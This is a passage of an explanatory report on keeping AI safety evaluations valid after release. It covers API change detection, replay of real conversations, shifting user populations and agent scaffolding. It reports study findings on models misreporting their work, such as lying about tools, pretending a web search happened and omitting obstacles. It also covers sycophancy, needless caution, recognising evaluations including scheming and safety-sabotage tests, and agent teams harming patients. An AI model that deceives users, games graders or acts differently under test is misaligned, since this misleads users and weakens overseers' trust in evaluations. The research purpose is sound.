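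*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reaches the same conclusion about 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts), none of which documents a full chain of custody. The paper also reports four small probes of live systems, which found that behaviour could vary with the type of response, the host, the language and the date. One probe repeated its prompts over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. The probes don't establish what caused the variation, and an update is only one possibility. As TAIRC points out, OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that identical requests can produce different answers even under such settings.

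### Comparing samples of answers

Without a chain of custody, an outsider has to infer changes from behaviour. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found large differences between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those versions had different labels, so the researchers already knew that something had changed. Catching an unannounced change requires repeated testing, which soon becomes expensive with ordinary benchmarks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one project tested five models four times a day and gave up after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

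A cheaper approach ignores whether the answers are correct and asks only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do it like this:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model.
2. Collect the same number from the API.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. Average this for pairs within the trusted set, pairs within the API set, and pairs with one answer from each.
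4. Calculate the distance: (average within the trusted set) + (average within the API set) − 2 × (average across the sets).
5. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate. If the real distance exceeds at least 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the models differ.

Suppose pairs within either set agree at 20 positions on average, but pairs across the sets agree at only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the models were identical, pairs across the sets would also agree at about 20 positions, and the distance would be close to zero.

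In simulations, this test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed from the original as much as another developer's model would.

The test needs a trusted copy of the model, which anyone can download for Llama. For a closed model, the only possible reference is a set of earlier answers from the same API, so the auditor depends on someone having kept the raw outputs. The distance is also a weak guide to what changed. It explained only 39% of the variation in how much services differed in accuracy on a coding test, and there's no reason to expect it to predict harmful answers any better.

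*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of fingerprint as Bruckner in a newer test that is cheap enough to run every day. The researchers prompt a model 50 times for each of five simple choices, such as picking a letter, number or colour, and compare the frequencies of its answers with those of 1,000 stored answers per prompt. For each prompt, a statistical test gives the probability that so large a difference would arise by chance. The five probabilities are then combined so that strong evidence from one prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones. The method distinguished nearly every pair among 16 current models. For the four models whose costs the researchers analysed, it was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

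The researchers then kept the model the same and changed its settings. With GPT-6 Sol, every large change, such as a new persona or a long added context, set off the alarm every time. Someone looking for dishonest resellers would count these as false alarms, but they are useful to a safety evaluator because new instructions can invalidate a propensity result just as a new model can. Worryingly, though, some large changes to the settings of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash never set off the alarm in 100 audits.

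A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to prevent this with prompts that look like ordinary traffic. As *DiFR* (2025) describes the test, the auditor gets one answer to each prompt from the API and checks how highly a local copy of the model ranks the chosen token among its typical choices. If the models match, the ranks should spread out evenly. The auditor must again be able to download the model.

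### Tracking token probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these values. The values wobble from request to request, so they average each token's value over many requests and compare two periods:

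*S* = (1/*n*) · Σ |*a*ᵢ(period 1) − *a*ᵢ(period 2)|

Here *a*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i*, and *n* is the number of tokens observed. A shuffling test like the one for answers shows whether *S* is larger than expected by chance. Hourly checks with this log-probability method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. In tests on small models with known changes, the log-probability method could detect a single step of further training.

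The researchers watched 189 API services for more than four months and compared each day with the day before. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. None of the companies they contacted about earlier suspected changes confirmed one. Two didn't answer and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because only the text of the tokens changed and the probabilities stayed the same.

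Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method also can't tell whether a change came from retraining or new hardware, and it has difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of further training that alters the weights much less. A change that affects only later parts of an answer, such as its length, can leave the first token unchanged.

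### Repeating prompts that produce a tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that achieves much of this sensitivity without access to token probabilities. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most likely token. But for some prompts two tokens are practically tied, and the model alternates between them. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model stops giving one of the two answers.

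To find such prompts, the researchers send very short random inputs three times each and keep those whose answers vary. They found at least one for 78% of the 131 services they searched. They then send each prompt they kept 50 times to establish the reference, and three times a day afterwards.

With only three answers, a perfect two-way tie will look broken a quarter of the time, because all three will agree by chance (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). The researchers therefore average over up to five prompts and count a change only if the shift lasts at least four days. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, they found eight changes. Together AI's public notes directly confirm one of them, in which the host had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

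The four-day rule removes false alarms but misses short episodes. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o after three days, so the rule could miss an update like that. Partial changes are also hard to detect. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. At that rate, only two or three of 15 daily test requests would have been affected. Miao and colleagues can estimate the share of requests that go to a substitute model. When requests are split evenly between the original and the substitute, and each prompt is answered 50 times, the estimate is typically off by about 6 percentage points. But their simulation assumes that the provider diverts requests at random.

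### What a quiet detector leaves open

For safety, the largest gap is that these prompts include no harmful requests. A provider could switch off a filter that blocks questions about weapons without changing the reply to "x" or the choice of a colour, so none of the three kinds of test would detect it. To check that filter, an auditor also has to repeat some of the harmful requests from the baseline. A small measured change isn't reassuring either, because *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that a single harmless update can misalign a model.

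Outsiders may not be allowed to test what is being served. Six of the nine companies in the scorecard restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either directly or through clauses about competing products. Cohere, which came second for transparency, forbids use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing and rules for when a change should require a new evaluation.

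## Estimate the effect of changing users and uses

A safety result can go out of date even if the system stays the same, because people start using it for other things. A chatbot whose users mostly ask about programming may rarely give a harmful answer, then do worse once they ask about their relationships. To detect this, the evaluator needs test inputs that resemble what people send now. Checking that the served system matches the baseline won't reveal the problem, and neither will rerunning the old test, which still contains the old questions.

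Developers have such inputs in their logs. In June 2026 OpenAI published a detailed study of how to use them, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In it, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replay recent conversations through a model the company is about to release and count how often it misbehaves.

### Replaying real conversations

The method, which they call deployment simulation, works like this:

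1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Cut each conversation off immediately after the sampled message and discard the rest.
3. Let the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
4. Grade the answers. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and a grader with fixed instructions then counts each kind. The share of bad answers is the forecast.
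5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Suppose someone asked the old model for help with a tax form, got an answer, and then asked how to hide some income. The new model receives both questions and the old model's first answer, and writes only the second answer.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, chats with attached files, and users who don't let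 OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The rates therefore describe consumer chats with OpenAI's reasoning models.

### The old rate is hard to beat

Williams and colleagues calculate each forecast's error by dividing the larger of the predicted and real rates by the smaller. If the forecast is 10 bad answers in 100,000 and the real rate is 15, the error is a factor of 1.5, which was also the median across the forecasts, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The method can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

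A much cheaper forecast is that nothing will change. Anyone who cites an old evaluation makes this assumption, so the comparison matters for re-validation. To score the two forecasts for GPT-5.4, the researchers used a standard measure of how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true:

loss = −[*K* · log *p* + (*N* − *K*) · log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate, and *K* is the number of bad answers among *N* real ones. A lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher than that of the old rates (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was lower). Some of the rates, per 100,000 answers, show why:

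| Behaviour | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Simulated forecast | Real rate (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

Common behaviours dominate the average. The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, but its loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled the gain from that prediction. Most of its remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall in this behaviour, but the real rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

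The simulation did better where behaviour changed a lot. It had a smaller error than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change a lot, so an evaluator can't use the simulation for those and the old rate for the rest. The old rate was a reasonable guess for many behaviours over a few months and one new model. But using it always means predicting no change, and for lying about tools it was wrong by a factor of three.

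The researchers registered these forecasts on 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4 came out but before they looked at the real rates. They had registered a first set on 6 March, before the release, but it did not clearly beat the old rates either (p = 0.64), and they improved the simulation after the release. They later found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting them made both rivals look better.

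### Hard test questions can point the wrong way

The other baseline was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of tests built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only nine kinds of forbidden content. Across three changes of model, the real rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the tests in seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the tests in 16.

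Three of the tests' six misses concerned extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer in the extremism tests, so the scores stayed the same while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. In another miss, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of the test prompts about violent wrongdoing, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Hard prompts are still useful for finding out what a model does under pressure, but neither a worse score nor a stable one shows whether users are receiving more harmful answers.

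The simulation also estimated the rates more accurately than the tests did for six of the nine behaviours. The advantage was barely significant (p = 0.047), and because the researchers had corrected the tests' figures after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the result as confirmation.

### Changed inputs or an unfaithful simulation

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. Williams and colleagues separate these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. The total error is then a product of two parts:

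real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations ÷ forecast)

The first part measures the simulation's faithfulness, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same on both sides. The second measures the effect of using old conversations. Suppose the real rate is 12, the simulated rate on new conversations is 4, and the forecast from old conversations is 8. The first part is then 3 and the second is ½. These two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of only 1.5.

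For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5. This figure is the study's most direct estimate of the error that outdated inputs cause over a short period, since the old conversations came from December and January and the new ones from March. It also includes the effect of leaving GPT-5.2's answers in the conversations.

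The researchers suspect that the main fault was software that generated answers differently from the live product, which they have since corrected. Tools are harder to reproduce. A web search may return different results a month later, and an agent that edits files needs the files as they were. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. For coding agents, the researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' replies, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies, and read-only access to network services. When a judge tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without these aids.

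Running fresh questions through an unrealistic test setup may give a worse estimate than running questions a few months old through a realistic one.

### Rates also move between releases

The researchers also tracked the rates weekly within the three earlier deployments. At the median, a behaviour's rate varied more within one deployment than between neighbouring deployments. For the quarter of cases with the most variation, the rate varied more between deployments, so the biggest jumps came with new models.

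OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of changes in what users asked. It therefore doesn't show that changing use matters as much as changing models. Some of the variation must also be due to chance. If the GPT-5 sample was spread evenly over its 14 weeks, each week had about 14,000 conversations, and unsafe answers about self-harm, at 5.6 per 100,000, would turn up less than once a week. Whatever the reason for the variation, a rate measured in one week of a deployment may not hold for the next. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations, although they used longer periods themselves.

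Forecasts based on much older conversations were less accurate. WildChat is a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, which volunteers shared in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer the last message in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Age is only one possible cause, because WildChat's volunteers may never have resembled ordinary ChatGPT users.

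An outsider without access to private logs could still learn something by replaying WildChat conversations. This method correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for dishonest behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

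### Which inputs look like a test

Replayed conversations should also make it harder for a model to recognise re-validation as a test. To check this, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched its private reasoning for mentions of being in an alignment test and, more broadly, of how its overseers would judge it.

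| Source of the transcripts | Labelled an evaluation | Remarks about an alignment test | Thoughts about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the grading) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (a public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

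GPT-5.2's near-perfect recognition of ordinary tests is less alarming than it looks, because the model was answering a direct question and relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py. The reasoning is better evidence that a model thinks about tests without prompting, but 26.80% isn't typical of the scheming tests. Nearly all the remarks about testing came from one large test about sabotaging safety evaluations, where they appeared in 43.68% of transcripts. The figure was below 5% in most of the other scheming tests.

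Replayed conversations are very close to real ones on the first measure and within a factor of 2.6 on the other two. But these averages cover mostly harmless chats, so they can't show whether the few dangerous requests in the sample, which matter most for safety, look more like tests to the model.

### Safety over a long conversation

Deployment simulation replaces only one answer in each conversation. Early experiments with several new turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, so one answer may be enough for average use. It is less likely to be enough for a user who keeps pressuring the model.

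Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three small open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, about medical treatment or building a weapon. A second copy of the same model then played a persistent user, and a classifier, Llama Guard, labelled every answer safe or unsafe. In the short version, each side wrote two alternative messages at every turn, which produced 2,048 conversations from each opening request. In the long version, each side wrote only one message per turn, and conversations continued for 101 messages after the opening request, with 2,500 conversations for each model and request.

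The share of safe answers fell from 85–100% for the first answer to 38–61% by the sixth and 15–44% by the 51st. At each point, Google's Gemma had the lowest share, on the medical request, and Meta's Llama had the highest, on the weapon request.

The first-turn figures are rough. In the short version, each comes from two answers in each of ten runs, so 85% means 17 out of 20. Such a small sample can't explain a fall to 15%, but the grader might explain part of it, because a hostile conversation history could make Llama Guard more likely to call an ambiguous answer unsafe. The results also don't isolate the effect of length, because repetition, accumulated text and the model's own earlier concessions all increased together. Openly harsher requests are an unlikely explanation, since the simulated user's messages generally became safer by the classifier's labels while the assistant's answers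 got worse.

The experiment used only two requests and a relentless user, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. It does show that a test made of single questions may cover little more than the start of a conversation. If people start having longer conversations, the test result covers less of what they experience. Deployment simulation can miss the same problem, because the new model responds to a history in which the old model may have refused every time, so the simulation never tests how the new model behaves after making concessions of its own.

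Established users seem to rely on chatbots more. Six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The extra messages could come from more conversations as well as longer ones, so an evaluator should measure conversation length directly.

### How quickly users and topics change

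Consumer use of ChatGPT has changed a great deal in two years. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers individual accounts from July 2024 to September 2026. Over roughly that period, OpenAI's figures show that writing fell from 34% of requests to 21% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). Practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1%, and coding help is down to 4.6%. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026). Work messages declined steadily through the end of 2025 (Axios, *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads*, 2026), so this kind of drift looks more like the ageing of a face than a model update does.

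New features can shift use faster. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that messages about images and other media grew to 7.8% of the total after OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026. The users are changing too. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from users over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English. A test written in English for young professionals would fit today's users less well than earlier ones.

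Some of these changes reflect people moving between products. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that coding agents are probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Among OpenAI's business customers, Codex produced 64% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output tokens in June, according to the company's *Enterprise signals*. If coding questions on ChatGPT fall, developers therefore still need coding tests just as much, but they need to run them on the product where the coding now happens.

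The mix of uses on Claude.ai shifted within three months. Anthropic's March Economic Index report (2026) found that personal use rose from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Coursework fell partly because students were on winter holiday. New users also contributed to the shift, since the newest users devote 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who joined a year earlier.

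The mix of uses can also change between weekdays and weekends. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) put the share of personal use at around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more about medical problems and seek more emotional support. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample of conversations should therefore cover whole weeks, and a comparison between two samples should allow for holidays and deadlines.

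Safety risks differ between topics. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming that someone was being persecuted. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they were much more common in personal areas such as relationships. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time. The new models could explain the rise, but so could a change in who left feedback, and the researchers can't tell which. User complaints wouldn't have resolved this, because users rated these conversations more favourably than average.

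### When only the mix of users changes

The overall failure rate can rise even if the rate for each group stays the same. For example, a hypothetical assistant might fail in 12 of every 1,000 personal conversations and 1 of every 1,000 others, and its developer might plan to withdraw it if the overall rate reached 10 in 1,000. The shares below are Anthropic's figures for November and February, with work making up the remainder.

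| Use | Failures per 1,000 | Share in November | Share in February | Adds to total in November | Adds to total in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 46% | 46% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Coursework | 1 | 19% | 12% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Personal | 12 | 35% | 42% | 4.20 | 5.04 |
| **All** | | **100%** | **100%** | **4.85** | **5.62** |

The overall failure rate rises by 16% and the safety margin shrinks from 5.15 to 4.38, even though the assistant has not changed. The ordinary shift from weekday to weekend would raise the rate more, from 4.85 to almost 6.5.

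An evaluator can calculate this without new tests if the baseline has separate results for each group. The overall rate reaches the limit of 10 only when personal use makes up about 82% of conversations. If the personal failure rate were 9 instead of 12, no mix of these groups could reach the limit, because an average can't exceed its highest component.

The same arithmetic separates a change in use from a change in behaviour. If *w* is a group's share of use and *r* its failure rate, then, adding up over the groups:

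change in total = Σ (new *w* − old *w*) · old *r* + Σ new *w* · (new *r* − old *r*)

Suppose an update before February had cut the personal failure rate from 12 to 11. The total would still have risen from 4.85 to 5.20, because the changed mix adds 0.77 and the lower failure rate subtracts only 0.42. Someone who saw only the totals would blame the update for the rise, although the update had made it smaller. Fitting a separate line to each person's fingerprint scores guards against the same mistake.

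The accuracy of the calculation depends on how the groups are chosen. "Personal" covers both recipes and suicidal thoughts, so if weekend users mention suicidal thoughts more often, the group's failure rate rises along with its share. Finer groups help until each has too few test items to give a reliable rate. Splitting by conversation length as well as topic would be sensible, given how far safety fell in Salmani and Lewis's experiment.

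Reweighting can't estimate the effect of a use that the baseline never covered. If an evaluation from before April 2026 contained no image requests, there is no failure rate for those requests to multiply by 7.8%, so the evaluator has to write new test items.

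## Test again when the software around the model changes

The image tool that OpenAI released in April 2026 changed both what people asked ChatGPT for and the system that answered them. A developer can change the system without retraining the model by changing its scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and steps to follow, or joins several models together. A snapshot that passed its safety tests in March can be part of a very different system by June, even with identical weights.

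### How the same model becomes a different system

A language model takes in text and produces text, and the scaffolding controls what goes in and what happens to the result. If a model without tools writes a command that deletes a folder, the user only sees a bad suggestion, but if the scaffolding passes the command straight to the computer, the computer deletes the folder. The model's output is the same in both cases, so grading only the text doesn't reveal the difference.

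New instructions can change a model's output. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, more often than its predecessor. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A test run in Codex may therefore understate how often the model omits obstacles for a customer who uses it without those instructions.

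InfoQ (2026) describes an experimental memory feature in Codex that lets the agent carry notes from one context window (the text a model can read at once) to the next and search earlier windows. A wrong note could therefore affect the agent's work much later. A test that starts a new conversation for every item never uses this memory.

Longer runs give an agent more chances to do harm. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a harmful action at each step. Over *n* steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is:

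P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This is about 2% for 20 steps and 18% for 200, so a developer who raises the step limit can use up a safety margin without changing anything else. The formula assumes that the risk per step stays constant, which may be optimistic given how far safety fell in Salmani and Lewis's long conversations. The underlying problem is that the test grades single outputs but people use the system for whole tasks, which Henry (2026) calls "scope invalidity" in *Beyond Static Snapshots*.

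### Six models in four configurations

The largest controlled comparison here is by Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, who put the same 2,617 questions to six models in four configurations:

- **Direct:** one call to the model.
- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, for up to five rounds.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
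- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer one each, and a final call combines the answers.

The questions came from benchmarks for social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and whether models refuse the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench). Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of those excluded were 2,000 sycophancy responses mistakenly collected from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. A program scored the multiple-choice answers. Another model judged the remaining fifth, after Gringras removed signs of which model and configuration produced them.

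| Configuration | Safe responses | Change from direct (95% confidence interval) | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points (−1.2 to −0.2) | Yes |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points (−1.5 to −0.2) | Yes |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points (−8.1 to −6.4) | No |

The last column gives the results of an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test can miss a difference because the sample is small, so it can't show that two configurations are equally safe. For an equivalence test, the researcher chooses the largest acceptable difference before collecting data, then checks that the whole 90% confidence interval falls within that limit in either direction. Gringras set the limit at two percentage points. The interval for ReAct ran from −1.19 to −0.30 and the one for multi-agent from −1.37 to −0.28, so both passed.

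A limit of two percentage points may be too loose for a rare harm. It equals 20 answers in 1,000, but the hypothetical support assistant that gave 4 harmful answers in 1,000 had a safety margin of only 6. A developer with a margin that small needs a tighter limit and a much larger test.

The effects also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Under the multi-agent configuration, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 each lost 3.9 points, while Llama 4 gained 3.8. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points, but the scores of Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. When Gringras tested each scaffold on each benchmark separately, only four of the 12 combinations passed the equivalence test.

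The clearest case is sycophancy, where map-reduce changed the average rate of non-sycophantic answers by just 0.4 points because Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. One possible reason is that users in this benchmark describe themselves before asking for an opinion. Opus repeated their politics, values or views in its sub-questions for half of the items, and Llama 4 for a quarter. Both models gave sycophantic answers far more often on those items, though this is a correlation that Gringras looked for afterwards.

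Scaffolding explained only 0.5% of the variation in results across the study, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% figure measures the average effect of each scaffold, so effects in opposite directions cancel out. Developers still need to re-test because they deploy one model in one configuration and need the result for that combination.

The good result for ReAct probably doesn't extend to agents with powerful tools. In the study, ReAct's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text. Where records show whether a model used a tool, it did so in only about a quarter of responses. The study also didn't test for dangerous capabilities or scheming.

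### How much of the map-reduce loss came from the answer format

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually removed the choices because each call that answered a sub-question received only that sub-question. In the 150 runs that Gringras traced, the lettered options appeared in half of the original questions but in at most 4% of the inputs at any of these intermediate steps. The final call received the full question again, but had to choose an option using answers that other calls had produced without the options.

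To measure the effect, Gringras gave the options back to every call and repeated 200 of the bias and misconception questions with five models.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
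| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, the models lost 173 safe answers and recovered 103, about 60%. This share can't be applied to the full 7.3-point loss, because the test covered only two of the benchmarks. In each call, the restored version also included an instruction to consider the options, which may itself have helped.

The revised paper does not support as strong a conclusion as an earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, which attributed the scaffolding effect to question format. Removing the answer options from otherwise identical questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, but every call in that experiment included the whole question, so it couldn't reproduce what map-reduce does. The revision also cut the format gap for BBQ from 16.2 points to 4.8, a correction larger than the whole map-reduce effect.

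Llama 4 refused 94.4% of unsafe requests when called directly and 83.2% under map-reduce. These requests weren't multiple choice, so missing answer options can't explain the drop. The model's overall score rose slightly under map-reduce, so a developer who looked only at the total would have missed the change. A likely explanation is that splitting a harmful request can produce sub-questions that look harmless, but the study didn't test this.

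The details of the software matter more than its name. On 50 of the bias questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points under Gringras's map-reduce but only 4 under a version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, that also included the original question in every call. The sample is small, but the comparison suggests a simple first check for any system that delegates, which is to log what each call receives and look for missing information.

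### Instructions to be careful can backfire

Gringras's multi-agent critic looked for bias, among other faults. On BBQ questions where the passage didn't contain the answer, it raised the share of correct "unknown" responses from 96.8% to 98.6%. But where the passage did contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the wording of the review. Mild wording changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points in all six models. Forceful instructions to check for bias lowered every model's score, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, and the models more often answered "unknown" even when the passage gave the answer. Similar instructions to check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points.

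A developer who adds a safety instruction should therefore test for excessive caution as well as for the harm the instruction targets. The developer should also run the test on the model that will receive the instruction, since the same words had almost ten times as much effect on Mistral as on Opus.

### Teams of agents

Many newer systems go beyond having a critic check a complete answer and divide a project among agents that each do one part. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following the standards of behaviour set for the models.

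In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. They could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14, so staying within it meant missing at least half the cases.

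The researchers gave this task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, and ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A single-agent result therefore doesn't predict how a team will behave, and neither does a team's result on a different task.

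Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause on the sepsis task is diffusion of responsibility. A single agent usually ran the finished software on patient data, noticed that it missed cases and tried to fix it. Team members tended to keep to their own parts, so they were less likely to test the whole system or fix its faults. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. When the researchers allowed for whether anyone had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points.

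This explanation is plausible but not settled. The model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run ended, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were Anthropic's. Both tasks forced a choice between safety and business goals, so the gaps may be smaller in everyday work.

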